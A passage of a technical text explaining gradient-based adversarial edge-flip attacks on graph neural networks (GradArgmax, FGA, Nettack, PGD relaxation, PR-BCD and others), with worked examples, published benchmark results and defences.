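Suppose an attacker treats the 0s and 1s of the adjacency matrix A as continuous values and moves each by ε = 0.1 in the direction of its gradient's sign. An absent edge with a positive gradient becomes 0.1, and an existing edge with a negative gradient becomes 0.9. Neither value is valid in an unweighted graph, and rounding to 0 or 1 restores the original graph for any ε below 0.5.

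Rounding after a step larger than 0.5 gives the same graph as a full step of 1. That graph has an edge wherever the gradient is positive and none wherever it is negative, whatever the original graph looked like. Cora, a citation network with 2,708 papers, has 5,429 edges and 3,665,278 pairs of nodes. If a loss over the whole network had a positive gradient for half of those pairs, a full step would leave a graph with about 1.8 million edges.

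A sign step on edges therefore either changes nothing or changes edges throughout the graph, so a useful attack has to limit the number of changes instead of their size.

### The best k flips

Suppose the attacker may make at most k edge flips, each of which adds a missing edge or removes an existing one. In an undirected graph the edge between u and v occupies two entries of A, so its gradient is the sum of both:

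gᵤᵥ = ∂J/∂Aᵤᵥ + ∂J/∂Aᵥᵤ

A flip changes the entry by +1 if the edge is missing and by −1 if it exists. The expression 1 − 2Aᵤᵥ gives the right value in both cases. Let Sᵤᵥ be 1 for the pairs the attacker flips and 0 for the rest. The same linear approximation that led to FGSM then gives

J(A′) ≈ J(A) + Σ Sᵤᵥ · (1 − 2Aᵤᵥ) · gᵤᵥ

where the sum runs over all pairs of nodes, counting each pair once, and at most k of the Sᵤᵥ are 1.

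Every flip uses the same amount of the budget, and each pair adds its own term if flipped and nothing otherwise. So the best choice is to flip the k pairs with the largest positive values of (1 − 2Aᵤᵥ)gᵤᵥ. If fewer than k values are positive, the attacker should flip only those pairs.

With a limit on the sum of all changes, an image attack puts the whole change into one pixel, but a graph attack spreads it over k node pairs because an edge can't change by more than 1.

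Choosing which edges or features to change requires both the sign and the size of the gradient, whereas FGSM uses only the sign. Each edge can change in only one way, since a missing edge can only be added and an existing one removed. The sign shows whether that change would raise the loss, and the size determines whether it ranks among the k best changes.

### An example with four nodes

An example graph has nodes 1 to 4 and edges 1–2, 1–3 and 3–4. An attacker wants the model to misclassify node 1. To keep the arithmetic short, the model is a GCN without scaling or ReLU. Nodes 1 to 4 start with the values 0, 2, 1 and −3. A positive value means that a node's features point to node 1's true class, and a negative value means that they point to the wrong one.

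In each of two rounds, every node replaces its number with the sum of its own and its neighbours' numbers. After one round the four numbers are 3, 2, −2 and −2. In the second round node 1 adds its own 3 to the 2 and −2 of its neighbours and gets 3. A positive result means the right class. The attacker's loss is the negative of this result, and its gradients are:

| Pair | Edge now? | Gradient g | (1 − 2A) · g | Effect of a flip |
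| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | yes | −4 | 4 | Deleting it raises the loss |
| 1–3 | yes | 1 | −1 | Deleting it lowers the loss |
| 1–4 | no | 5 | 5 | Adding it raises the loss |
| 2–3 | no | −3 | −3 | Adding it lowers the loss |
| 2–4 | no | 3 | 3 | Adding it raises the loss |
| 3–4 | yes | 3 | −3 | Deleting it lowers the loss |

The gradient of 5 for the pair 1–4 has two parts because a new edge would add node 4's starting value of −3 to node 1's first sum and node 4's later value of −2 to the second.

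With one flip allowed, the attacker adds 1–4, and node 1's result drops from 3 to −2, which puts it in the wrong class. With two flips, the attacker also deletes 1–2, and the result drops to −6. The pairs 2–4 and 3–4 have the same gradient, but only 2–4 is a candidate for a third flip, because 3–4 is already an edge and can't be added again. A full sign step would flip 1–2, 1–4 and 2–4, half of all the pairs in the graph.

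The predicted effects are exact in this toy model. In a real GCN, edge scaling and the ReLU make them approximate and sometimes very inaccurate.

### GradArgmax

Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) were among the first to select edges this way, in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*. Their attack, GradArgmax, gives every pair of nodes a coefficient that is 1 if the pair has an edge and 0 if not. It multiplies each message in the network by its coefficient and computes the gradient with respect to every coefficient. It then greedily picks the pairs with the largest absolute gradients, adding an edge if the gradient is positive and removing one if it is negative. The attack needs full access to the trained model, whose weights stay fixed.

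Dai and colleagues tested it on a very small budget. The attacker could delete one edge, no more than two steps from the target node, and could add none. They compared it with random deletion, with a genetic algorithm that repeatedly mixes and mutates candidate solutions, and with a reinforcement-learning agent that learns which edges to change. Exhaustive search, which tries every permitted deletion, gives the most damage any attack could do. These are the accuracies of a GCN on 1,000 test nodes in each of three citation networks, and on 812 in Finance, a network of e-commerce transactions:

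| Attack | Needs from the target model | Citeseer (%) | Cora (%) | Pubmed (%) | Finance (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 71.6 | 81.0 | 79.9 | 88.7 |
| Random deletion | Nothing | 67.6 | 78.5 | 79.0 | 87.4 |
| GradArgmax | Gradients | 63.0 | 71.3 | 72.4 | 86.3 |
| Genetic algorithm | Class probabilities | 63.7 | 71.2 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | Predicted labels | 62.7 | 71.2 | 72.8 | 85.4 |
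| Exhaustive search | Predicted labels | 62.5 | 70.7 | 71.8 | 85.2 |

On the citation networks, GradArgmax achieved 93% to 95% of the largest possible drop in accuracy. On Finance it achieved 68%, against 94% for reinforcement learning. Using the gradient therefore worked well on three of the four networks, but it had no clear advantage over methods that need less access to the model. Random deletion also did fairly well on Citeseer, with 44% of the possible drop, because the average paper in that network has fewer than three links and a random choice often hits an important one.

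GradArgmax did much worse when the task was to classify whole graphs. Dai and colleagues generated random graphs and trained a network to count the separate pieces in each, from one to three. The attacker was not allowed to change the true count. On the smallest graphs, with a network of four message-passing rounds, accuracy was 98.9% without an attack, 95.1% after random changes, 95.8% after GradArgmax and 65.3% after the genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm beat GradArgmax in all twelve combinations of graph size and network depth, and GradArgmax beat random changes in nine of them.

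Dai and colleagues suspect that the last layer of this network gives most edges similar gradients. The layer sums the representations of all nodes, so backpropagation sends the same signal to each of them. Ranking edges by gradient size would then do little to distinguish them.

### The Fast Gradient Attack

The Fast Gradient Attack, or FGA, applies the same selection rule to edge additions as well as deletions, and with a much larger budget. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding*, describe it in these steps:

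1. Train a GCN on the original graph.
2. Compute the cross-entropy loss for the target node alone, and its gradient with respect to every entry of A.
3. Average the two entries for each pair of nodes, so that the graph stays undirected.
4. Find the pair with the largest absolute gradient, skipping any pair where the gradient calls for adding an existing edge or deleting a missing one.
5. Flip that pair and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

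The loss in step 2 uses the target's true class, which a real attacker may not know.

FGA recomputes the gradient after every flip, so despite the word "fast" in its name, it is an iterated attack, the counterpart of BIM. Choosing all k flips from one gradient corresponds to FGSM.

Chen and colleagues allowed up to 20 flips per target and retrained the GCN on the altered graph before checking its answer. They compared three versions of FGA with Nettack, which scores flips without a gradient, and with two random attacks. One of these, DICE, deletes some of the target's links at random and connects the target to nodes of other classes. The other flips random pairs anywhere in the graph. Each cell gives the success rate and then the average number of flips, where a failure counts as 20:

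| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Political blogs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGA, any pair | 100% / 2.5 | 100% / 3.5 | 87.9% / 8.4 |
| FGA, only pairs that include the target | 100% / 3.2 | 100% / 3.9 | 85.7% / 8.8 |
| FGA, only pairs without the target | 88.3% / 6.8 | 91.4% / 7.7 | 25.5% / 17.6 |
| Nettack | 92.9% / 6.1 | 87.5% / 6.9 | 83.0% / 11.9 |
| DICE | 55.0% / 9.1 | 70.4% / 9.9 | 50.3% / 11.9 |
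| Random flips | 6.3% / 17.0 | 2.5% / 19.4 | 0% / 20.0 |

The comparison with random flips overstates FGA's advantage, since twenty random pairs out of millions will rarely touch the target's neighbourhood. DICE is a better control because it also works on the target's own links, and it uses class labels to choose which ones to change. On Cora, it still needed almost three times as many flips as FGA limited to those links, so the gradient clearly helps.

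A budget of 20 flips is large, however, because a paper in Cora has four links on average, and 20 flips are more than enough to replace them all. The average number of flips is therefore more informative than the success rate. On Cora that average was 3.2, which is still equal to most of an ordinary paper's links. FGA needed more flips and failed more often on the political blogs, which have about 26 links each. When it could change only a blog's own links, it failed on more than half of the 40 best-connected blogs.

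The flips chosen on the GCN also worked on other models. Chen and colleagues tried them on five methods that turn nodes into vectors, including DeepWalk, which learns from random walks through the graph. When allowed to flip any pair of nodes, FGA succeeded on every target in Cora for all five methods, although it needed about 5.6 flips instead of 2.5.

### Nettack and the FGSM baseline

Nettack, the attack of Zügner and colleagues, chooses edges without using the gradient. It trains the simplified GCN on the graph and its known labels, then computes the score gap that each permitted flip would produce. The score gap is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the current class. Recomputing Â² for every candidate would take far too long, but one edge flip changes only a few of its entries, and Zügner and colleagues derive a formula that updates each in constant time. Nettack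 makes the edge or word flip that gives the largest score gap, then repeats the search.

The attacker needs the graph and the training labels but not the target model's parameters, because the simplified GCN is a surrogate for the target. Nettack also rejects any edge flip that would visibly change how many nodes have one link, two links and so on (the degree distribution).

As a baseline, Zügner and colleagues ran FGSM directly on the target node and forced the result to stay binary. That constraint turns FGSM into a way of picking flips by their gradient. The random baseline added edges between the target and nodes of other classes. Each attack had a budget of the target's degree plus two, and a fresh GCN then trained on the altered graph. The share of targets that it still classified correctly was:

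| Attack | Cora (%) | Citeseer (%) | Political blogs (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90 | 88 | 93 |
| Nettack | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| FGSM, kept binary | 3 | 7 | 41 |
| Random edges to other classes | 61 | 60 | 36 |

On the two citation networks, FGSM was nearly as effective as exact scoring and far more effective than choosing edges at random. On the political blogs, it was less effective than choosing edges at random. This was also true with DeepWalk as the classifier, which classified 37% of targets correctly after FGSM and 30% after the random attack. Zügner and colleagues attribute the gap between FGSM and Nettack to the gradient, which often predicts the effect of a flip poorly and sometimes has the wrong sign.

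Chen and colleagues found that FGA beat Nettack on all three networks, which seems to contradict this. But only Nettack had to obey a rule about node degrees, and each paper tested its own method against someone else's. Ngo and colleagues, who had no stake in either attack, compared the two with up to five flips per target. They tuned the target models and repeated every test on several splits of the data.

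The ranking of the attacks depends on the type of graph. On networks where linked nodes usually share a class, Nettack was the best of seven attacks, with an average rank of 1.65 when the target model retrained on the altered graph, and FGA was second with 3.23. On two Wikipedia networks where linked pages often belong to different classes, FGA was first with an average rank of 1.92, and Nettack was second to last. On Squirrel, one of these two networks, one flip by FGA made a GCN misclassify 62.4% of targets, compared with 1.9% for one flip by Nettack.

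Ngo and colleagues also found that nodes with many links are hard to attack with so few flips. The seven attacks fooled undefended models on only 5% to 28% of them. Nettack did far better in its original tests, where at most 5% of nodes with 100 or more links kept their correct class. But the budget in those tests grew with a node's number of links, so the attacker could make over 100 changes to each of those nodes.

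### The cost of scoring every pair

The gradient for a graph has an entry for every pair of nodes, most of which have no edge between them, so it can be much larger than the graph itself, unlike the gradient for an image. Dai and colleagues say that the computation GradArgmax needs grows at least with the square of the number of nodes, and warn that it can't scale to large graphs without further approximation.

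The full gradient matrix is small for Cora, but the ogbn-arxiv network has 169,343 nodes and 14.3 billion pairs of nodes, so its matrix would take about 115 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023) reports that the standard PGD attack on edges could not run on this network because it needed too much memory. Ngo and colleagues tried seven attacks on the same network with a limit of 120 hours each, and only three finished.

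The simplest remedy is to restrict which node pairs the attacker considers. On Cora, an attacker who changes only the target node's own links has to score 2,707 pairs instead of 3.7 million, and one who only deletes nearby edges has even fewer to score. Dai and colleagues used a similar restriction to run GradArgmax on Finance, a graph with 2.4 million nodes.

SGA, the attack from *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, computes gradients only on a small piece of the graph around the target. It was the most effective of the three attacks that finished on ogbn-arxiv. With one flip, it made a GCN misclassify 36.7% of the targets, compared with 16.0% for the gradient-free baseline of Ngo and colleagues. With five flips, the rates were 58.7% for SGA and 36.7% for the baseline.

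## Why gradients misjudge edge changes, and methods that correct for it

Zügner and colleagues found that FGSM chose worse edges than Nettack did, and they attributed this to the gradient. The gradient gives the effect of a tiny change to an edge, but a flip changes the edge's value from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, and the loss can change nonlinearly over that range.

### Adding and removing a neighbour

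Suppose a node's output is the average m of its d neighbours' values. If every possible edge has a weight of 1 when present and 0 when absent, the output is the weighted sum of the values divided by the sum of the weights. The derivative of the output with respect to the weight of an edge to a node of value v is (v − m)/d, whether or not the edge exists. The gradient-based estimate of the change is therefore |v − m|/d in size for both adding and removing such a neighbour.

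The true changes differ, because a flip also alters how many values go into the average:

adding: |v − m|/(d + 1)

removing: |v − m|/(d − 1)

Suppose a node outputs the mean of its two neighbours' values, 0 and 2.4, and an attacker wants to raise that output from 1.2. The attacker can add a neighbour of value 2.4 or remove the neighbour of value 0. Both values lie 1.2 from the mean, so the gradient estimates that either edge flip would raise the output by 0.6. Adding the neighbour actually raises it by 0.4, to 1.6, while removing the other raises it by 1.2, to 2.4, three times the increase.

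The error is largest for nodes with few links. With four links, the average in Cora, the estimate is 25% too high for an addition and 25% too low for a removal. With 20 links, both errors are 5%. In a GCN, the edge scaling changes the sizes of these errors, and the ReLU adds further curvature.

### A flip with the largest gradient can achieve nothing

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023) prove in *Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* that flipping the edge with the largest gradient need not raise the attacker's loss. The change in loss after a step is the gradient's estimate plus a remainder. The remainder shrinks faster than the estimate as the step gets smaller, so an attacker can always raise the loss on continuous inputs by choosing a small enough step. An edge flip has a fixed length of 1, and over that distance the remainder may cancel or outweigh the estimate.

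Their counterexample has two missing edges. The gradient is 1 for the first edge and 0 for the second, so the attacker adds the first. This doesn't change the loss, although adding the second edge would have raised it. The function x − x² + y² behaves this way. It is 0 at both (0, 0) and (1, 0), but 1 at (0, 1).

Zhang and colleagues also counted how often this happens on a Facebook network of 1,045 users. Their attacker tries to make a model unfair by widening the gap between two groups in the share of users who get a positive prediction. They compared single edge flips chosen by two methods, starting from the same graph and surrogate model. Direct scoring flips each candidate edge and recomputes the gap. Metattack, a gradient attack by Zügner and Günnemann, takes into account how the model will retrain on the altered graph. Direct scoring widened the gap 28 times and narrowed it once, while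 Metattack widened it 5 times and narrowed it 5 times.

Metattack's poor result has another possible cause besides the jump from 0 to 1. The gap counts predicted labels, so it has no useful gradient, and Metattack had to use the gradient of a smooth version built from predicted probabilities. Some of Metattack's bad flips may come from that replacement.

### Why gradient attacks join nodes of different classes

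Gradient attacks add far more edges than they remove, and most of the new edges join nodes of different classes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure*, explain this with a target node with n₁ neighbours in its own class and fewer, n₂, in another. The model's confidence in the correct class is the share of neighbours in that class, n₁/(n₁ + n₂).

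The attacker can lower this share by adding an edge of weight δ to a node of the other class, or by reducing the weight of an edge to the target's own class by δ. The confidence after the addition minus the confidence after the reduction is

(δn₂ − δn₁ + δ²) / ((n₁ + n₂)² − δ²)

For a tiny δ this is negative, because n₁ is larger than n₂. Adding the edge therefore does more harm, and the gradient favours it. The paper concludes that the best strategy on an idealised graph is to add edges between nodes of different classes.

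That conclusion assumes a tiny δ, but a real flip has δ = 1. With three neighbours in the target's class and two in the other, adding a neighbour from the other class or removing one from the target's class lowers the confidence from 0.6 to 0.5. The gradient estimates are 0.12 for adding and 0.08 for removing, which wrongly favours adding. With four neighbours against one, adding is better, lowering the confidence by 0.13 against 0.05 for removing, but the gradient estimates of 0.16 and 0.04 exaggerate the difference. Adding is better here, unlike in the averaging example, because a neighbour from the majority class is already close to the mean, so removing it changes little.

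The preference shows in the share of Cora's edges that join papers of the same class. With a budget of 5% of the edges, the attack by Liu, Wang and colleagues reduced this share from 0.744 to 0.702. Using the entire budget to add edges between classes would give about 0.709. They then added a penalty that keeps the share close to its original value. At the strictest setting, the share fell only to 0.727, and the attack still lowered a GCN's accuracy by 8.8 points, compared with 13.0 points without the penalty.

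### Integrated gradients

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, replace the gradient at the starting graph with an average of gradients taken along a path. They illustrate the problem with a ReLU, whose output rises by 1 when its input rises from 0 to 1, even though software returns a gradient of 0 at 0. The gradient is 1 at every later point, so the average correctly predicts the increase of 1.

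The attack then works as follows:

1. To score removals, start from a graph with no edges and strengthen all the existing ones together in m small steps, recording each edge's gradient at every step.
2. To score additions, use a path that ends at a graph in which every pair of nodes has an edge.
3. Average the recorded gradients for each pair.
4. Flip the pairs with the best scores until the budget runs out. Binary node features go through the same procedure.

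Wu and colleagues built two versions. IG-FGSM averages the gradient of the loss, and IG-JSMA averages the gradient of the predicted class's score.

Integrated gradients correct for curvature by averaging gradients along a path on which all edges change at once, whereas a flip changes only one edge. Suppose a node two steps away affects the target through two consecutive edges, so that its contribution is the product of their weights, here 1. Removing either edge removes the whole contribution, and the plain gradient correctly scores each edge at 1. Integrated gradients score each at 0.5, because both weights are small early in the path.

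The method also needs more computation, with m gradients for every pair of nodes instead of one. Wu and colleagues use more steps for targets that the model classifies with a small margin. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) argue in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* that the extra computation restricts integrated gradients to small graphs and to attacks on models that are already trained.

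### Sampling the gradient along one flip

Liu, Luo and colleagues keep the idea of averaging but apply it to one edge at a time, and only to a shortlist. They call this edge discrete sampling, and it is part of their attack AtkSE. For each flip, the attack

1. computes the plain gradient for all pairs and discards impossible flips, as FGA does,
2. keeps the 64 pairs with the largest gradients,
3. sets each of these edges to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 in turn, computes the gradient each time and averages the five results,
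4. flips the pair with the best average.

In the averaging example, the plain gradient gave 0.6 for both flips. These five samples give 0.37 for adding the neighbour and 1.03 for removing the other. The true effects are 0.4 and 1.2, so the samples rank the two flips correctly.

Because of the shortlist, AtkSE needs only 20 extra gradient computations per flip when it processes 16 candidates at a time, however large the graph. But the shortlist is based on the plain gradient, so if the gradient's error excludes a good flip, the sampling can't recover it.

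AtkSE is a poisoning attack, so the target model trains on the altered graph. The closest attack that uses the plain gradient is Meta-Self, the version of Metattack that labels the unlabelled nodes with the surrogate model's predictions. With 5% of the edges flipped, AtkSE lowered accuracy by an average of 1.3 points more than Meta-Self across two kinds of network and four datasets. AtkSE was the stronger attack in seven of the eight cases and 1.5 points weaker in the other.

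### Errors that come from the surrogate model

Only part of AtkSE's gain comes from dealing with the jump. Liu, Luo and colleagues identify two further errors in the gradient that arise in the surrogate model. First, the gradient depends on the surrogate's random starting weights. When they retrained a surrogate 500 times from different starting weights, the gradients of two edges averaged about 0.004 and 0.007, but the two ranges overlapped, so an attacker who trains only one surrogate may pick the weaker edge. Second, small random noise in the node features made the gradient fluctuate.

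AtkSE reduces the first error with momentum, carrying over part of the gradient from earlier flips much as MI-FGSM does on images. It reduces the second by averaging gradients over five slightly noisy copies of the features. Removing the sampling along the flip raised target accuracy by 0.8 points on average across the eight cases, removing the momentum raised it by 0.9, and removing the noisy copies raised it by 0.5. The randomness of the surrogate therefore weakened the attack about as much as the jump from 0 to 1 did.

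*What Does the Gradient Tell* points to a different weakness of the surrogate. A GCN averages neighbours at every layer, which blurs the differences between nodes that an attacker wants to exploit. The remedy is a new surrogate, SMMP, that also passes the unaveraged features through each layer. Its test used 5% of the edges, with a GCN trained on the altered graph as the target:

| Attack | Change to the plain gradient attack | Cora (%) | Cora-ML (%) | Citeseer (%) |
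| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 81.7 | 84.0 | 69.9 |
| Random flips | – | 81.2 | 82.8 | 67.8 |
| Meta-Self | None | 75.8 | 76.2 | 60.4 |
| AtkSE | Corrected gradient | 73.7 | 74.0 | 59.5 |
| GraD | Different loss | 71.4 | 75.0 | 55.8 |
| SMMP | GraD's loss and a new surrogate | 68.7 | 68.2 | 55.7 |

Correcting the gradient gained 0.9 to 2.2 points over Meta-Self. Changing the loss gained 1.2 to 4.6 points, and the new surrogate added another 0.1 to 6.8. Estimating the effect of each edge flip more accurately therefore helps only modestly compared with the attacker's other choices.

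These rankings don't always hold in other researchers' tests. In *Everything Perturbed All at Once*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) also tested GraD against a GCN on Cora, changing 5% of the edges, and accuracy fell only from 83.6% to 82.3%. They used the largest connected component of each graph, and they note that the GraD paper used the whole graph.

### Letting edges be partly present

Another approach postpones the jump until the end. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, relax the choice of flips, so that each pair of nodes has a value s between 0 and 1 in place of a yes or no. The values must sum to at most k, the number of flips allowed. The attack then runs PGD on s:

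sₜ₊₁ = Π(sₜ + η · ∇ₛJ(sₜ))

Here η is the step size, and Π returns s to the allowed set by subtracting the same amount from every value and then clipping the results to between 0 and 1. The amount is chosen so that the clipped values sum to k. Suppose a step produces the values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 and the attacker may make one flip. Subtracting 0.25 gives 0.65, 0.35 and −0.05, and clipping the last value to 0 makes the sum 1.

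This update uses the gradient itself, because a sign step from s = 0 would give every pair with a positive gradient the same value and lose the ranking between them.

At the end, the attacker treats each s as the probability of flipping that pair and samples a set of flips. With the values above, 23% of the samples would flip both of the first two pairs, which exceeds the budget, and another 23% would flip nothing. Xu, Chen and colleagues therefore sample several times and keep the set of flips that does the most damage within the budget.

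Relaxation corrects two weaknesses of greedy selection. It computes the gradient at intermediate values as well as at the original graph, so the gradient reflects some of the curvature. It also lets the attacker revise every choice at every step, whereas a greedy attack cannot undo an early flip. However, relaxation needs a value of s for every pair of nodes, and the whole edges the attack finally draws differ from the fractional graph it optimised. On small budgets the benefit can be slight. In the one-flip tests on Cora by Ngo and colleagues, PGD and PR-BCD came within about four points of FGA, which uses no relaxation.

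Relaxation also requires a model whose output is meaningful when an edge has a weight between 0 and 1. A GCN qualifies because it multiplies messages by the entries of the adjacency matrix. Many graph transformers, which let every node attend to every other, instead represent edges through derived quantities such as the shortest-path length between two nodes. That length jumps when an edge is added, so an attacker must first define how it should change as the edge's weight rises from 0 to 1.

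### Learning the probability of each edge

Differentiable Graph Attack, or DGA, from *Everything Perturbed All at Once*, narrows the gap between fractional and whole edges by drawing a real graph in every round. It gives each pair of nodes a score, the logarithm of an unnormalised edge probability, and repeats these steps:

1. Add random noise to the scores and connect each node to the few others with the highest totals. The result is a sparse graph made of whole edges.
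2. Update the surrogate's weights with a single training step on this graph, in place of full retraining.
3. Compute the gradient of the attack loss and use it to update the scores.

At the end, DGA compares the learned probabilities with the original graph and chooses flips from the node pairs that changed most in the useful direction. One run works for any budget, whereas Meta-Self retrains its surrogate after every flip.

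The table compares a faster version of DGA, which ignores how the training step itself depends on the graph, with Meta-Self. The accuracies are those of a GCN trained on the altered graph, and the costs are for a budget of 5%:

| | Citeseer | Cora | Political blogs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy without attack (%) | 71.8 | 83.6 | 95.0 |
| 1% of edges, Meta-Self / DGA (%) | 71.5 / 68.8 | 82.1 / 79.9 | 85.0 / 91.3 |
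| 5% of edges, Meta-Self / DGA (%) | 66.9 / 66.9 | 75.5 / 78.1 | 76.4 / 87.0 |
| Seconds, Meta-Self / DGA | 114 / 14 | 172 / 15 | 225 / 13 |
| Memory in gigabytes, Meta-Self / DGA | 17.6 / 1.3 | 22.0 / 1.6 | 18.5 / 1.1 |

DGA does more damage on the two citation networks when it makes very few flips. When the flips equal 5% of the edges, it does less damage on Cora and much less on the political blogs. Its main advantage is that it uses less time and memory.

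### Updating one block of pairs at a time

DGA still stores a score for every pair of nodes, and so does PGD. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, avoid this with PR-BCD, which stands for projected randomised block coordinate descent. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023), which builds on the method, describes it as a relaxed attack that handles only a random block of pairs in each round:

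1. Pick a random block of pairs and treat all others as unchanged.
2. Take a gradient step on the values in the block and project them, so that the expected number of flips stays within the budget.
3. Keep the promising pairs and replace the rest with new random ones.
4. After the last round, draw several sets of flips and return the one that works best.

Memory use now depends on the block size. A block of one million pairs takes 4 megabytes, compared with about 115 gigabytes for the full gradient matrix of ogbn-arxiv. But with blocks of that size, 500 rounds would cover at most 3.5% of the pairs, so PR-BCD may miss the best flips.

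Geisler and colleagues also give every value in the block a tiny positive minimum, because some software treats an edge of weight zero as missing and returns no gradient for it. They sample the pairs with replacement and drop the duplicates, which is faster on GPUs. On ogbn-arxiv, a large graph, this loses only about 35 pairs from a block of a million.

An attacker with a single target node can also search fewer candidate edges, as SGA does. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) notes that linking the target to a node of its own class can even protect it, so the search can skip those edges.

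*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) applies block updates to financial networks, where two accounts can have many transactions between them. The attack rewires transactions, so PGD would need a value for every combination of transaction and account. The adapted PR-BCD instead considers a block of transactions and a sample of accounts for each one. The block must contain at least as many transactions as the attacker may rewire, or part of the budget would go unused.

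### Attacks against defended models

Attacks tend to join dissimilar nodes, so defenders can look for such edges. Wu and colleagues delete edges between very dissimilar nodes before training. They measure the similarity of two papers by the Jaccard score, which is the number of words the papers share divided by the number that occur in either. In one Cora-ML example, Nettack removed a link between two papers with a score of 0.113 and added links to two papers that shared no words with the target.

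*Everything Perturbed All at Once* tested the Jaccard filter and GCN-SVD, which keeps only the broad patterns in the adjacency matrix. With 5% of Cora's edges flipped, the Jaccard filter raised accuracy from 75.5% to 78.8% under Meta-Self and from 78.1% to 80.8% under DGA. GCN-SVD reached only 77.7% on the clean graph. The attacks lowered its accuracy to between 71.3% and 72.4%, and DICE, which uses no gradient, did as much damage as the best gradient attack.

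In all these tests the attacker chose the flips using an undefended surrogate, and the defence then processed the altered graph. The results therefore show how well the defences work against an attacker who doesn't know about them. An attacker who knew about them could consider only node pairs similar enough to survive the filter, or compute the gradients through a model that includes the defence. The penalised attack of Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) partly tests this. It kept two thirds of its effect on Cora while adding far fewer suspicious edges, but they ran it only against undefended models.

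Xu, Chen and colleagues train the model on graphs altered by their relaxed attack. They report better resistance to both gradient and greedy attacks, with no loss of accuracy on clean graphs.

### Graphs that change over time

Social and communication networks gain and lose edges every day, and some models use a sequence of snapshots to predict, for example, which links will appear next. An attacker then has to choose when to flip an edge as well as which edge to flip. A single budget for the whole sequence would allow all the flips in one snapshot, which would show up as a sudden spike in edge changes.

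Sharma, Trivedi and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Dynamics-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Discrete-Time Dynamic Graph Models*, limit the attacker's changes at each step to ε times the number of changes the graph has undergone since the previous snapshot. If 200 edges change every week and ε is 0.1, the attacker may flip 20 edges a week. With 20 flips in each of two consecutive weeks, the two snapshots differ by at most 240 edges instead of 200.

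The TD-PGD attack follows the relaxation of Xu, Chen and colleagues but projects each snapshot onto its own budget. To turn the relaxed result into whole edge flips, it tries the flips with the highest values, then random draws, and keeps the most damaging set. The main baseline is a greedy attack that finds the flip with the largest gradient in each snapshot, then makes whichever of these flips lowers the prediction most.

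In link prediction tests of three models on three networks, TD-PGD did more damage than the greedy attack and two simple baselines, with one exception. The drop in performance was up to four times as large as with the other attacks, and the greedy attack was often no better than random flips. Sharma and colleagues stopped the greedy attack after 300 seconds per target, at least three times as long as TD-PGD took. When the task was to classify authors in a co-author network, TD-PGD lowered the accuracy of one model, EvolveGCN, by 30% of its original value, compared with 5% for the other attacks, but all the attacks did about equally well against another model, DySAT. Relaxation helped much more here than in the single-flip tests on Cora, but the gain depended on the model.

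An attacker working in real time can't see later snapshots or undo earlier flips, so Sharma and colleagues tested a version that uses the prediction loss at each step instead of the loss at the end. It usually performed nearly as well as the original attack, but did poorly in two of the nine combinations of model and network.

They also checked whether the flips would trigger a detector that tracks how fast the model's internal representation of the graph changes. The altered sequences differed significantly from the originals in 40 of 117 cases. For EvolveGCN, the model the attack harmed most, the difference became significant once ε reached 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the network.

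## Attacking a classifier when the true classes are unknown

FGSM needs a class label to compute the loss. An attacker can see what a photograph shows, but not which command a stretch of brain signal encodes, and most nodes in a citation network have no label. Attackers usually substitute the class the model predicts, as Ismail Fawaz and colleagues did on their 85 datasets.

### Why the predicted class works

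At first sight this seems pointless, because the loss for an answer the model already gives is close to its minimum. But the gradient there is only small, not zero. Let zₖ be the model's score for class k before the softmax, pₖ the probability after it, and c the class in the loss. Then J = −log p_c and

∇ₓJ = Σ pₖ (∇zₖ − ∇z_c)

where the sum runs over all classes except c. Each term points towards inputs on which class k gains on class c. With two classes there is only one term, and since the other class has probability 1 − p_c,

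∇ₓJ = (1 − p_c)(∇z_other − ∇z_c)

If the model is 90% sure of c, the factor in front is 0.1, and if it is 99.9% sure, the factor is 0.001. The sign function discards this factor because it is the same for every input value, so very confident predictions cause no trouble until they exceed the computer's numerical precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, p_c rounds to exactly 1 once the score of c leads by about 17, and one of the gradient's two terms becomes zero. At a lead of around 100, the other term does too, and the sign step has no direction. An attacker can avoid this by differentiating the lead itself, z_c − z_other.

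(Squared error behaves differently. If an attacker puts a model's own forecast into that loss, the gradient is exactly zero.)

### What the model's mistakes cost the attacker

With two classes, swapping the label in the loss reverses the gradient, so the attacker can only choose between two opposite sign steps. Using the predicted class as the label always gives the step away from the current prediction. If that prediction is already wrong, the step moves the input toward the true class.

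Suppose a two-class model gets 800 of 1,000 test inputs right. If an attack that uses predicted labels flips every prediction, the 200 wrong answers become right, which leaves an accuracy of 20%. An attacker who knows the true labels flips only the 800 and pushes the other 200 further into the wrong class, for an accuracy of 0%. If the model is right only 60% of the time, flipping every prediction leaves an accuracy of 40%. The same mechanism can raise a bad model's accuracy, as when FGSM did so on DiatomSizeReduction.

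Using predicted classes in place of the true ones weakens an attack less when there are more classes, because changing a wrong prediction may produce another wrong one. If the attacker only wants to change the classifier's output, the predicted class is the right label to use.

### Brain-signal classifiers

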